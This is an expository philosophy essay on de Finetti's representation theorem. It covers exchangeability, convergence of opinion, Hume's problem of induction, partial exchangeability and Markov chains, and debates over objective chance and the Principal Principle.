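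However, typical sequences need not be probable. Someone who gave them a probability of 1 would be certain that the relative frequency will never settle, which is hardly more modest than Tom's certainty that it will. The topological definition also depends on which question the person asks. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem, but not for some more complex ones.

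The philosopher Simon Huttegger replied to Belot in 2015 that most of the worry disappears if convergence is understood in terms of a large but finite number of observations. For any finite number of draws, Tom leaves room for failure. For example, his credence that he will favour the wrong composition after 11 draws is about 0.0003. More draws reduce this credence, but never to 0. The certainty that Belot objects to arises only in the infinite limit, and nobody can make infinitely many draws.

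On Huttegger's reply, Tom is less than certain of success at each stage, but the 0.0003 is still his own credence, calculated on the assumption that the urn is 90% or 10% white. If the urn held five balls of each colour, he would be just as confident, but neither composition he considers would be right. Another reply is to reject, as de Finetti did, the rule that probabilities add up over infinitely many possibilities. Without it, the rules of probability no longer require certainty of convergence, so people may give some credence to failing even in the limit.

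### When two people come to agree

Suppose Nora and Sam watch the same draws. Nora's μ is uniform. Sam is more confident of a limit near one half, and his μ is that of a Pólya urn starting with fifty balls of each colour. After t whites in n draws, Nora's predictive probability of white is (t + 1)/(n + 2) and Sam's is (t + 50)/(n + 100). After 60 whites in 100 draws these are 0.598 and 0.55, and after 6,000 in 10,000 they are 0.600 and 0.599. The difference is never more than 49/(n + 100), whatever colours they see, so the gap between their predictions shrinks to zero even if the relative frequency never settles.

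If two people's mixing distributions both give positive weight to every interval, their predictions both tend to the limiting frequency of any sequence that has one, so the difference between their predictions tends to zero.

Tom's and Nora's predictions may never come to agree. If 60% of the draws are white in the long run, Nora's predictions tend to 0.6 and Tom's to 0.9. Before any draws, the two also disagree about whether their predictions will come to agree. Tom is certain that the limiting frequency will be 0.9 or 0.1. Nora's predictions would follow the frequency to either value, so he is certain that they will agree in the limit. Nora's uniform μ gives probability 0 to a limit of exactly 0.9 or 0.1, so she is certain that Tom's predictions will never settle on the right frequency and that the two will not agree.

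David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people give probability 0 to the same events, each is certain that their opinions about the whole future will merge. For exchangeable credences, this condition means that their mixing distributions give zero weight to the same sets of values of θ. Nora's and Sam's mixing distributions do, although their shapes are very different. Bouchard-Côté states a related result for a person who starts with the wrong prior. If Ruth picks an urn at random and Sam is wrong about the weights she used, his credence will still concentrate around the urn she picked, provided his weights are positive for the same sets of urns as hers.

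Two people can agree about the next draw and still disagree about the long-run frequency. Suppose the urn is 90% white. After enough draws, Tom and Nora will give almost the same probability to white on the next draw, and to any pattern in the next hundred. But Tom's credence that the limiting frequency is exactly 0.9 will approach 1, while Nora's will stay at 0.

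## Should beliefs about repeated trials be exchangeable?

In 1739 David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of bread, which has always nourished us. We can imagine without contradiction that the next piece will be poisonous, so logic alone cannot rule it out. We also cannot justify the expectation by arguing that nature has been regular until now, because that argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

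Hume's argument leaves open whether logic could show that the next piece of bread will *probably* nourish us. De Finetti's theorem seems to offer something like this, since people with exchangeable credences usually come to expect the frequencies they have seen. But they also need a reason to have exchangeable credences.

### An answer from consistency

De Finetti thought philosophers had the order of explanation backwards. In a 1938 passage that Jeffrey quotes in *Probabilism and Induction*, de Finetti wrote that probability theory has "autonomous validity, whereas induction is the derived notion". On this view, Tom does not need a principle that nature is uniform. If his credences are exchangeable, he can work out what to expect from the rules of probability.

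Zabell argues that people who consider every pattern with the same number of successes equally likely must, to be consistent, expect later trials to show roughly the same frequency of successes as earlier ones. Lomas quotes the passage in *Symmetry and Its Discontents*, a review of Zabell's essays.

The calculation that showed why the frequency settles can put a number on this. Compare the share of white in the first n draws with the share in the next m. The misses now have coefficients 1/n and −1/m, which again add up to zero, so the expected squared gap between the two shares is

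(1/n + 1/m)σ²(1 − ρ).

In an unlimited exchangeable series, ρ cannot be negative, and σ² is at most 1/4. For two stretches of 10,000 draws, the expected squared difference between their shares is therefore at most 0.00005, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the shares differ by five percentage points or more is at most 2%. This holds for every μ, so before the first draw Tom and Nora are both at least 98% confident that the shares will differ by less than five points.

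Someone with exchangeable credences may be confident that two stretches of draws will have similar frequencies of white, but lose that confidence after seeing the first stretch. For example, someone who treats the draws as independent, with probability 1/2 of white, has exchangeable credences but learns nothing from the results. They were sure the two stretches would match only because they were sure both frequencies would be close to one half.

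Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, illustrates the same problem with ravens. Someone who gives equal credence to every way of colouring 101 ravens black or white will still have a credence of exactly 1/2 that the last one is black after seeing 100 black ravens, even though the initial credences may look open-minded. So exchangeability is not enough to answer Hume, and the person also needs a suitable μ, such as one that gives every interval some weight.

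Jeffrey wanted an answer that assumed less. Suppose he tosses a die 100 times and counts 21 aces, without keeping track of which tosses gave them. If he now considers an ace equally probable on each of the 100 tosses and on the 101st, that probability must be 0.21, because the first 100 probabilities have to add up to 21. He needs no assumptions about pairs of tosses or about order, but he must judge, after learning the count, that an ace is as probable on the new toss as on each of the old ones. Even Laplace's rule does not quite meet this condition, since it gives an ace on the 101st toss a probability of 22/102, or about 0.216.

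### What the symmetry takes for granted

Jeffrey's argument and de Finetti's both start from the judgement that unobserved trials are like observed ones, which is close to the assumption Hume wanted justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. If Tom treats the third draw and the three-thousandth as interchangeable, he has already made that assumption.

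Schwarz imagines someone who starts out confident of seeing 100 black ravens followed by a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person expects the next to be white, and has broken no rule of probability or conditioning. Their credences are not exchangeable, because exchangeability would require them to consider a single white raven equally probable in each of the 101 places. But this is an objection to their credences only if there is something wrong with credences that are not exchangeable.

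Exchangeability also depends on how people classify what they see. Schwarz calls a raven "blight" if it is black and among the first 100, or white and later than that. All other ravens are "whack". Suppose one person has a uniform μ for black and white, and another has a uniform μ for blight and whack. Each person's credences are exchangeable in their own vocabulary but not in the other person's. Both then see 100 black ravens, all of which are also blight. By Laplace's rule, the first person has a credence of 101/102 that the next raven will be black, and the second has the same credence that it will be blight, which now means white.

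Schwarz is criticising a defence of de Finetti by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who accepts something like this. As long as people's credences are exchangeable under some classification, they will expect the past frequencies in that classification to continue. Schwarz thinks this gives up on Hume's problem. Our evidence strongly supports the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, and he thinks anyone who concluded the opposite from it would be irrational, however consistent their credences were.

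Jeffrey considers a similar complaint. Suppose you want to guess a stranger's weight, so you weigh someone who seems to have the same build, get 132 pounds, and guess 132 for the stranger. If consistency is the only requirement, a critic may ask, why not skip the weighing and pick any number? Jeffrey answers that logic doesn't forbid it, but people can't believe a number just by deciding to. Reading a scale and judging that two people are alike are both learned skills, and he sees no reason to accept the results of the first while demanding a proof of the second. This is a fair description of how people form opinions, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with somebody who sincerely expects the white raven.

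The philosopher Colin Howson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He thinks that an inductive inference can be sound, but only if it starts from suitable premises. Deductive logic does not supply its own premises either. Similarly, the theorem shows what follows from exchangeable credences, but the person who holds them must find support for them elsewhere. This is at most a partial answer to Hume, but it identifies the assumption he was asking about.

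### A judgement people may make

De Finetti saw exchangeability as a personal judgement about the structure of a situation, not a requirement of reason. People need some knowledge of the situation to make this judgement. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts him with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose early work treated such symmetries as requirements of rationality. On that approach, someone with no evidence about the order of the results ought to ignore the order.

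Tom ignores the order of the draws because he knows that he returns each ball and shakes the urn, even though he knows nothing about which colour is in the majority. If the same colours came out of a sealed machine, he would have no comparable reason to ignore their order.

On de Finetti's view, the justification for Tom's predictions also depends on the judgement that the draws are exchangeable. If he uses Laplace's rule while denying that they are exchangeable, he contradicts himself, because the rule implies that they are. He avoids the contradiction if he gives up the rule too.

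### When the colours alternate

Schwarz (2025), in the draft *De Finetti's Gambit*, argues that credences formed without special information should not be exchangeable. (Schwarz lists a paper called *De Finetti's Gambit and the Construction of Chance* as forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*.) Suppose a coin has alternated between heads and tails for 16 tosses, starting with heads. Heads then seems more likely than tails on the next toss, but it doesn't seem more likely after an irregular series of eight heads and eight tails.

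Suppose the two series of 16 are equally probable, as exchangeability requires. If heads is more probable after the alternating series, then that series followed by heads is more probable than the irregular one followed by heads. But these two series of 17 also differ only in order, so exchangeability fails.

Nora, whose μ is uniform, hears the colours WBWBWBWB. Four of the eight balls are white, so Laplace's rule gives her a probability of 5/10 = 0.5 that the next will be white. She would assign the same probability after any other arrangement of four whites and four blacks.

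Ada listens for what follows what. She treats the probability of white after a white and the probability of white after a black as two separate unknowns, with a uniform distribution for each. The last ball was black. Black has come up three times before that, and white followed every time, so her probability that the next ball will be white is

(3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

After WBBWWWBB, which has the same counts, she has heard white follow black in only one of three cases. Her probability of white is 2/5 = 0.4, while Nora's is still 0.5.

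Someone unsure whether to imitate Nora or Ada could start with a credence of 1/2 in each approach and update on the colours. Nora gives WBWBWBWB a probability of 1/630. Ada gives it 1/40 if she considers both colours equally likely for the first ball. After hearing this sequence, the third person has odds of 63 to 4 in favour of Ada's approach and a probability of 0.78 that the next ball is white. If the sequence is WBBWWWBB instead, the odds for Ada's approach are 7 to 8 and the probability that the next ball is white is 0.45.

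Schwarz's example is a serious problem for anyone who holds, like the early Carnap, that ignorance about order requires exchangeable credences. It is less of a problem for de Finetti, who could say that people who take alternation seriously do not judge the trials to be exchangeable. He would still need to explain how such people should learn from experience, and he began to do so in 1938 with a weaker condition, partial exchangeability.

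### Exchangeable within groups

Suppose a doctor records which patients recover, and sorts the patients by sex and by whether they had a new treatment or the old one. The doctor may regard two men on the new treatment as interchangeable, but not a man on the new treatment and a woman on the old one. The doctor's credences about recovery are then exchangeable within each of the four groups, but not across them.

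De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. If each group could go on without end, the doctor's credences are a mixture of hypotheses on which all recoveries are independent and each group has its own fixed probability of recovery. The mixing distribution μ is now over lists of four probabilities, one for each group, instead of single values of θ. If μ puts all its weight on lists in which the four probabilities are equal, the credences are fully exchangeable. If μ treats the four as independent, results in one group give no information about another.

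Most doctors would be somewhere in between. For example, a doctor might think that the probability of recovery on the new treatment is either 0.8 or 0.3 for each sex. The doctor has a credence of 0.4 that it is 0.8 for both, 0.4 that it is 0.3 for both, and 0.1 in each of the two ways they could differ. Before any results, the doctor's probability that a patient of either sex will recover on this treatment is 0.55. After one man recovers, this rises to 0.66 for the next man and 0.62 for the next woman.

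De Finetti regarded this as reasoning by analogy. Huttegger points out that the analogy's influence fades because the groups are connected only through μ. Once the doctor has seen a thousand treated women, one more result from a man makes almost no difference to the prediction for the next woman. Statisticians still develop the idea for data sorted in two ways at once. *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables* (2022), for example, uses it to restate classical models without parameters.

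### A thumbtack flicked from where it lies

Ada's credences fit a different case. Suppose she flicks a thumbtack across a table, always from the position in which it last landed, and writes 1 if it lands point up and 0 if it doesn't. The starting position may affect the result, so she can't ignore the order of the results. But she may think that only the starting position matters.

She then gives the same probability to any two sequences that start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition (0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1). For example, 001101 and 011001 both start with 0, and each has two transitions from 0 to 1 and one of every other kind. The sequence 000111 also has three 0s and three 1s, but only one transition from 0 to 1, so she may give it a different probability.

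Fully exchangeable credences always meet this condition, because the first result and the transition counts together determine how many 0s and 1s there are. But credences can meet the condition without being fully exchangeable. WBWBWBWB is the only sequence with its first colour and transition counts, so Ada can consider it much more probable than the irregular series with just as many Ws and Bs.

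A process in which the probability of each result depends only on the result before it is called a Markov chain. With two possible results, and a known first one, two numbers describe the chain: the probability a of a 1 after a 0, and the probability b of a 1 after a 1. The chain gives 001101 the probability

a²(1 − a) × b(1 − b),

and it gives 011001 the same. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem. If a process is recurrent, meaning that with probability 1 it keeps returning to its starting state, then it is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is partially exchangeable in this sense. Ada's uniform distributions for a and b are one such mixture.

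Recurrence is needed because the process has to give each number repeated tests. Suppose Ada is certain that the tack will land on 0 twice and on 1 forever after:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Her credences are partially exchangeable, but only trivially. The sequence, two 0s followed by 1s, has no transition from 1 to 0, so no other sequence has the same start and the same transitions.

Yet no mixture of Markov chains can reproduce Ada's certainty. For the sequence to begin 0, 0, 1, a chain must first stay at 0, with probability 1 − a, and then leave it, with probability a. The product a(1 − a) is at most 1/4, so a mixture gives this beginning probability at most 1/4, while Ada gives it 1. A chain has the same probability of leaving 0 every time it is there, so it can't be certain to stay the first time and certain to leave the second.

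If the process keeps returning to its starting state, each return begins a new block of results. Swapping two complete blocks changes neither the first result nor the number of transitions of each kind, so partial exchangeability makes the blocks exchangeable. Since there are infinitely many blocks, de Finetti's original theorem applies to them just as it does to draws. In Ada's example, the second block never ends, so there is no infinite sequence of blocks and the theorem doesn't apply.

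An approximate version of the result holds even when the tack is flicked only a finite number of times. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, considered finite sequences whose probabilities are also the same wherever in the sequence one starts counting. Any short run of consecutive results from such a sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

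### Patterns, memory and symmetry

Partial exchangeability lets Ada notice alternation, but she still misses slightly longer patterns. Suppose she hears WWBWWBWWBWW. If the pattern continues, black comes next. In Ada's records, white has followed white four times and black has followed white three times, so her probability of white is 5/9. She could track the last two colours instead of one, but she would then miss some patterns that depend on the last three.

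Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, concludes that rational credences have none of these symmetries. Without further information, people should be unsure whether a series comes from a stable chance process, a Markov process or a fixed rule, and their credences should mix all three. Even a little credence in a fixed rule can change a prediction. If Nora had begun with 1% of her credence on strict alternation starting with white, and had divided the rest as before, she would be 93% confident after WBWBWBWB that white would come next.

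Schwarz also suggests how much of de Finetti's theorem might still apply. Suppose a person divides their credence between a finite list of patterned sequences and a mixture of i.i.d. hypotheses. Their overall credence isn't exchangeable. But their credence conditional on the series not being on the list is still a mixture of i.i.d. hypotheses, as in de Finetti's theorem, because a particular unending pattern such as alternation has probability 0 on every i.i.d. hypothesis.

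The universal prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this idea further by favouring sequences that short computer programs can produce. Schwarz considers it an attractive candidate for the credences of an ideally rational person with no evidence. It has very few symmetries and almost never assigns the same probability to two finite sequences of the same length. If ideal reasoners start from this prior, de Finetti's theorem does not apply to their credences.

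Nobody could use Solomonoff's prior, though, because no program can compute it. Schwarz thinks this gives de Finetti a better foundation. Fifty coin tosses can come out in 2⁵⁰ ways, about 1.1 quadrillion, and no brain could store a separate probability for each or revise them all after every toss. A beta distribution over θ takes only two numbers, and the person adds 1 to one of them after each toss, however long the series. Schwarz conjectures that the brain does something similar, which would make symmetrical credences almost inevitable for creatures with limited memory, whether or not an ideal reasoner would have them.

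The calculation is a good reason to want some symmetry in one's beliefs, but a weaker reason to want exchangeability in particular. Ada needs four numbers and the colour of the last ball, which is hardly more of a burden than Nora's two numbers. Saving memory doesn't answer Hume either. The person who sorts ravens into blight and whack also needs only two numbers, plus a count of the ravens so far, and still expects the next one to be white.

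## Does the theorem make objective chance unnecessary?

De Finetti did not believe in objective chances, and he thought his theorem showed how people could learn from repeated trials without them.

Suppose Sam and Tom are about to toss a bent coin many times. Sam believes in chances, and has credence 1/2 that the chance of heads is 0.9 on every toss and 1/2 that it is 0.1. Tom does not believe in chances, but he assigns sequences of heads and tails the same credences he had for the two-composition urn, with heads in place of white.

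The first toss lands heads. Sam is now 90% confident that the chance of heads is 0.9, so his credence in heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Tom divides his initial credence that the first two tosses both land heads, 0.41, by his initial credence that the first lands heads, 0.5, and also gets 0.82. They will agree on the price of every ticket on the tosses, whatever results they see, and differ only about whether Sam is learning a fact about the coin.

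### De Finetti's argument

The argument from the theorem has four steps:

1. Tom's credences about the tosses are exchangeable, and he can extend them to an unlimited series.
2. By the representation theorem, they are therefore the same as the credences of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, with μ as that person's opinion about the chance.
3. The two people also respond to evidence in the same way, so anything Sam works out about the coin's future by reasoning about its chance, Tom can work out from his credences about sequences of tosses.
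4. People therefore do not have to assume that chances exist in order to learn from frequencies.

Schwarz points out that Sam's reasoning relies on two assumptions besides the rules of probability. Sam assumes that the tosses are independent given the chance, and that his credence in heads, given that its chance is 0.9, should be 0.9. Tom does not need either assumption, because in the mixture that represents his credences, the tosses are independent given θ and the probability of heads given θ is θ.

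In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2017), Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms conclude that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost." They add that the mathematics of inductive reasoning stays exactly the same. They are right about predictions, as Sam and Tom's bets illustrate. But Tom's success without believing in objective chance doesn't show that Sam is wrong to believe in it.

De Finetti's view went further than the theorem. According to *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he argued that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense. His slogan was "Probability does not exist". In a 1974 preface, reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he complained that attempts to give probability theory a "nobler" status had "only served to generate confusion and obscurity". He needed separate arguments to reject objective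 chances, because the theorem holds whether or not they exist.

### What θ refers to

When Tom draws from an urn, θ is the proportion of white balls, which he can check by counting the balls. A bent coin contains no such proportion, and although Tom can measure its shape and weight, none of these measurements is the number 0.9.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observes in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem* (1970) that de Finetti relied heavily on this contrast. According to Hintikka, de Finetti accepted unknown proportions in urns, apparently because they are objective facts that people can check directly, but rejected unknown probabilities for coins. De Finetti had called the usual definition of "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" nebulous. Hintikka objects that independence, at least, is not nebulous for a subjectivist, since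 de Finetti himself had given a fairly clear definition elsewhere: "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion". On this criticism, only the "unknown probability" needs replacing.

Hintikka also thinks the theorem lets subjectivists say more than some of them realised. The philosopher Ian Hacking had denied that it makes sense to bet on a general law, citing de Finetti in support. Hintikka replies that de Finetti's results show what such a bet would mean.

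Haldane's μ, which puts half its weight on θ = 1, can illustrate this. Under it, a ticket that pays a dollar if the first n draws are all white has a fair price, in dollars, of

1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)).

This is about 55 cents for ten draws and 50.5 cents for 99, and it never falls below 50 cents however many draws the ticket covers. Nobody could collect on a ticket for "every draw will be white", since there would always be more draws, but the prices of tickets for finite numbers of draws approach a definite value as the number grows. Tom can therefore have a credence in a general law without mentioning a chance.

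*'Plausibilities of plausibilities'* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) interprets θ differently. In its example, one of four people has tossed a coin. Cecily is a magician who always produces heads, and Algernon would have swapped in a double-headed coin. Gwendolen has no special skill, and nobody knows anything about Jack. Heads is certain if Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin, and has probability 1/2 if Gwendolen or Jack did.

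"θ = 1" can then stand for "Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin", and "θ = 1/2" for "Gwendolen or Jack tossed it". A distribution over θ becomes an ordinary opinion about who tossed the coin, rather than a credence about a chance or a mere mathematical device.

This works well for one toss, but a series of tosses needs finer distinctions. If Jack might be a trickster, a run of heads is evidence that he is one, so his tosses are not independent given only that he made them. We would have to divide Jack's case further, according to whether he is a trickster or an honest tosser. For an ordinary bent coin, it is not obvious which circumstances would make the tosses independent in this way. Someone who believes in objective chance will say that the missing circumstance is the coin's chance of landing heads.

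The limiting frequency in De Finetti's theorem is another candidate that does not involve chance, but nobody can inspect it as they could an urn.

### Keeping the word "chance"

A strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chances and uses μ only to summarise beliefs about outcomes. They would have to deny that a radium atom has a half-life, at least if a half-life is a fact about chances. Skyrms proposed a less drastic view, which he called a pragmatic reduction. On his view, having a certain opinion about the coin's chance of heads is just having exchangeable credences with the corresponding μ. Tom can say that the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1, and everyone can understand him by looking at his credences about tosses.

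The reduction explains what it is to have a credence about chance, but not what a statement about chance means. This causes difficulties when a statement is only partly about chance. Tom may want to say that the coin is biased towards heads *and* that at least one of the next three tosses will land heads. His μ covers only values of θ, so it does not include a credence for this combination. This is an example of the Frege–Geach problem, which is that anyone who holds that a kind of sentence merely expresses an attitude must also explain what such sentences contribute to longer ones.

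Schwarz solves it by extending Tom's credences. The extended credence that a given sequence of n tosses with k heads will occur, and that the chance lies in a set A of values, is

∫_A θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

This is the integral from de Finetti's theorem, restricted to the values in A. Tom's credence that the chance of heads is 0.9 and at least one of three tosses lands heads is 1/2 × (1 − 0.1³) = 0.4995. His original credences about outcomes determine all his extended credences, so he has assumed nothing new about the world.

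Schwarz calls the resulting view quasi-realism, a name philosophers use for attempts to keep the way realists talk without accepting their picture of the world. People can still call statements about chance true or false, but whether a statement is true depends on a complete list of chances as well as a complete course of events. When Tom says that a coin is biased towards heads, he conveys that he expects more heads than tails and that no individual result would change this expectation.

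Schwarz shows that such a view need not make chances depend on people's opinions. Tom's extended credences can include possibilities in which he changes his mind about the coin, and he has no reason to think that its chance would change too. He can also consider it possible that he is wrong about the chance, or that nobody will ever discover it.

An example from Schwarz raises a subtler worry. Radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, so each atom has a 50% chance of decaying within that time. Schwarz imagines a scientist who sees the same data as everyone else but, because of unusual symmetries in their credences, writes a textbook giving the half-life as 42 years. Other scientists will call this false, but on the quasi-realist view they seem only to be expressing the symmetries in their own credences.

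Schwarz answers that some starting credences are correct and others are not. Scientists ought to hold the opinions about chance that follow from correct starting credences, and the eccentric textbook author doesn't hold them. This answer works only if some correct starting credences have enough symmetry for the construction. As the previous section described, Schwarz doubts that an ideal reasoner's credences would have that symmetry, and suspects that symmetrical credences come from limited memory. That might explain why people find chances so convincing, since their brains would store beliefs about outcomes as beliefs about chances. It is less clear that limited human memory could make the textbook *objectively* wrong.

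### Half-lives and quantum theory

Realists about chance think these constructions leave something out. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis writes that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year "quite regardless of what anyone may believe about it", and that it would have that chance even if there were no similar atoms. He adds that if philosophers cannot understand this, the failing is theirs.

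Half-lives are hard for de Finetti to accommodate because they seem to explain how atoms behave. About half the atoms in any large sample of radium-227 decay within 42 seconds, and they would do so even if nobody had credences about them. Exchangeable credences explain why a physicist who has studied many samples expects this of the next one, but not why the atoms behave this way. A realist says that each atom has the same chance of decaying in that time, whatever the others do, and that these chances make a frequency near one half probable.

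De Finetti could deny that a theory of radioactive decay has to explain anything in this sense. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* interprets him as an instrumentalist about probabilistic theories, someone who regards them as tools for making predictions. An instrumentalist can use a half-life of 42 seconds to set credences without explaining why the tool works so well, but realists will want an explanation. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides make the same predictions.

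Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) defended a view close to Skyrms's in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a January post on the forum LessWrong. The "map" is a person's beliefs and the "territory" is the world. In one example, a doctor started with exchangeable credences about patients and has seen enough results for μ to concentrate near 0.6, so she gives a treatment a "60% chance of success". Nobody has to suppose that the treatment has a further property of being 60% likely to work. The post left quantum mechanics largely aside, and several readers objected.

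A commenter called TAG argued that evidence for degrees of belief is not evidence against objective chances. People clearly have degrees of belief, and the question is whether objective chances exist as well. TAG added that simplicity does not favour either side, because whichever of determinism and randomness someone takes as the default, the other looks like an extra assumption.

Another commenter, quiet_NaN, wrote that a blackjack player who wonders whether a face-down card is an ace is uncertain only because of missing information, as is someone predicting a chaotic but deterministic system. The commenter argued that the result of a quantum measurement is different, because theories that remove the randomness tend to be more complicated than those that keep it.

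Daniel Herrmann agreed with much of this. He replied that the theorem "doesn't rule out chances" and shows only that standard statistical reasoning does not need them. He still thought the result was a strong reason not to believe in chances for cards and chaotic systems, but he accepted that quantum measurements might involve real chance.

Whether objective chance is needed depends on which version of quantum theory is true. In GRW theory, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, a system's state occasionally collapses at random, and the laws give the chance of a collapse. In Bohm's version, particles move deterministically, and the probabilities come from our ignorance of their exact starting positions. Everett's version is also deterministic, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Herrmann noted that Everett took the numbers attached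 to branches to measure how typical each branch is, and that deriving probabilities from them seems to require an added principle about how rational people should think.

Herrmann thinks people should give GRW some credence, and anyone who does should also give some credence to there being chances. This is a much better reason to believe in chances than the success of statistics, which de Finetti's theorem can account for equally well without them. But it is a limited reason, because it has little bearing on coins, patients or tomorrow's weather.

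A commenter called cubefox pointed out that people say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which would be a contradiction if "probability" always meant the speaker's degree of belief at the time. Schwarz's extended credences can account for this sentence because they distinguish a person's opinion about a chance from the chance itself. The strict view can account for it only by changing what the sentence means.

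### Why credence is an expected chance

Realists need to say how chances should affect credences, and most use Lewis's Principal Principle. Its full version concerns a person's starting credences C, before any evidence. Let A be an outcome, t a time and E some evidence that is admissible at t. If C is reasonable, then

C(A | the chance of A at t is x, and E) = x.

Evidence is admissible if it bears on an outcome only by bearing on that outcome's chance. Lewis treats facts about what happened before t as admissible, including earlier tosses and the coin's shape. In his example, a lopsided coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Someone who remains certain that the chance of heads is 50% should still have 50% credence in heads on the next toss. The record is a good reason to give up that certainty, but it has no other bearing on the next toss. By contrast, a witness's report that the coin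 has just landed heads is inadmissible.

Usually people are unsure of the chance. In another of Lewis's examples, a person has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. By the Principal Principle, the person's credence in heads given each of these hypotheses equals the chance on that hypothesis. The rules of probability then require the person to average them:

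0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

In general,

credence in A = the sum of x × (credence that the chance of A is x),

taken over all the possible values x. This sum is the expected chance. It has the same form as de Finetti's formula for the single-trial probability, with chances in place of limiting frequencies.

The person's credence in heads is therefore 62%, although they are certain that the chance of heads is not 62%. Suppose they think that the tosses are independent given the chance, and that the chance is the same on every toss. By the bound from the law of large numbers, they should then be at least 99% confident that the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will be within five percentage points of the actual chance, and so near 35%, 50% or 80%. All three values are more than ten points from 62%, so the person's credence that the share will be within five points of 62% should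 be at most 1%.

If the chance of heads is 80%, the share of heads will probably be close to 80%, whatever the person believed beforehand. So a realist about chance does not expect the long-run frequency to match the person's credence, unless the person is already certain of the chance. Someone who rejects chances reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about the limiting frequency instead. The long-run frequency can therefore differ from the single-trial probability whichever of them is right about chance.

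### Deriving the Principal Principle

Schwarz asks why chances should guide credences at all, and imagines God creating a world with fundamental chances. God turns a dial to set the chance of heads, then chooses how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any setting is compatible with any series of results, so it is unclear how people could learn the setting by watching the coin.

Sam's answer is the Principal Principle, which makes his credence in a long run of heads much higher given that the dial is at 0.9 than given that it is at 0.1. But the rules of probability do not require him to accept the principle. Tom does not need an extra principle, because the theorem itself links θ to outcomes. Schwarz considers this the main advantage of de Finetti's approach. Realists can reply that the Principal Principle needs no deeper justification, and Lewis thought it captured everything people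 know about chance, but a proof would still strengthen their position.

Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, offer one that uses de Finetti's own theorem. They start by changing what a probabilistic law requires. An ordinary law for a fair coin says that the tosses are independent and that each has probability 1/2 of landing heads, so an endless run of heads has probability 0 but is still possible. Barrett and Chen's law makes such a run impossible, because it permits only infinite series of tosses that are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin.

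Roughly, a series is Martin-Löf random if no computable test can find a pattern in it that tosses of a fair coin would have probability 0 of showing. Strict alternation fails because a simple program can generate it, and any series in which the limiting frequency of heads is not 1/2 also fails. But the condition does not restrict any finite stretch, so a Martin-Löf random series could begin with a million heads in a row.

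Suppose Nora is certain that this law is true, and that given the law, her credences about the tosses are exchangeable. The proof has two steps:

1. The law logically implies that the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2, so Nora must be certain of this.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, someone with exchangeable credences who is certain of the limit treats the tosses as independent. Nora's credence in heads on any toss is therefore 1/2, and learning how other tosses landed does not change it.

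This is the Principal Principle for that law. The same proof works for a biased coin, for instance with a law whose random series have a limiting frequency of 0.9. Barrett and Chen also extend it to Markov chains, where the law fixes transition frequencies instead.

An ordinary law would not have been enough, because it gives probability 1 to a limiting frequency of 1/2 but does not imply it. Nora would need a further reason to be certain of that limit. She could not appeal to the rule that people should be certain of whatever has a chance of 1, because that rule is a case of the Principal Principle and the proof would be circular. Barrett and Chen avoid this problem by using a law that implies the limit, so Nora's certainty comes from logic.

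However, the law alone implies nothing about the next toss, because it allows any finite sequence of results at the start. Nora could accept the law and be certain that the first toss will land heads without contradicting herself or breaking any rule of probability, but her credences would not be exchangeable. The principle for single tosses therefore depends on the assumption of exchangeability. Barrett and Chen argue that this assumption has the same standing as inductive reasoning in general, which many philosophers accept without further proof. The derivation is thus only as secure as the answers to Hume in the previous section.

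The new law is also stronger than an ordinary one, but no observation could favour it, because every finite series of results is possible under both laws. The reasons for preferring it must therefore be theoretical. Barrett and Chen claim, among other advantages, that it solves a problem for philosophers who think the pattern of events determines the chances. Under an ordinary law, events in a world could by chance form a pattern that would make that law false, and the stricter law rules such worlds out.

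Another issue is the reliance on infinite sequences, but Barrett and Chen have a version for a history of 2¹⁰⁰ tosses, a number with 31 digits. Their finite law requires the share of heads to be extremely close to one half and excludes sequences that a short program could generate. This slightly disturbs exchangeability, because the law rules out strict alternation but allows most rearrangements of it. Still, with the margins they choose, a person who starts with exchangeable credences and accepts the law will have a credence in heads on any one toss that differs from 1/2 by less than one in 100 trillion. The drawback is that no definition of randomness for finite sequences is uniquely correct, so the exact content of the law depends on conventions.

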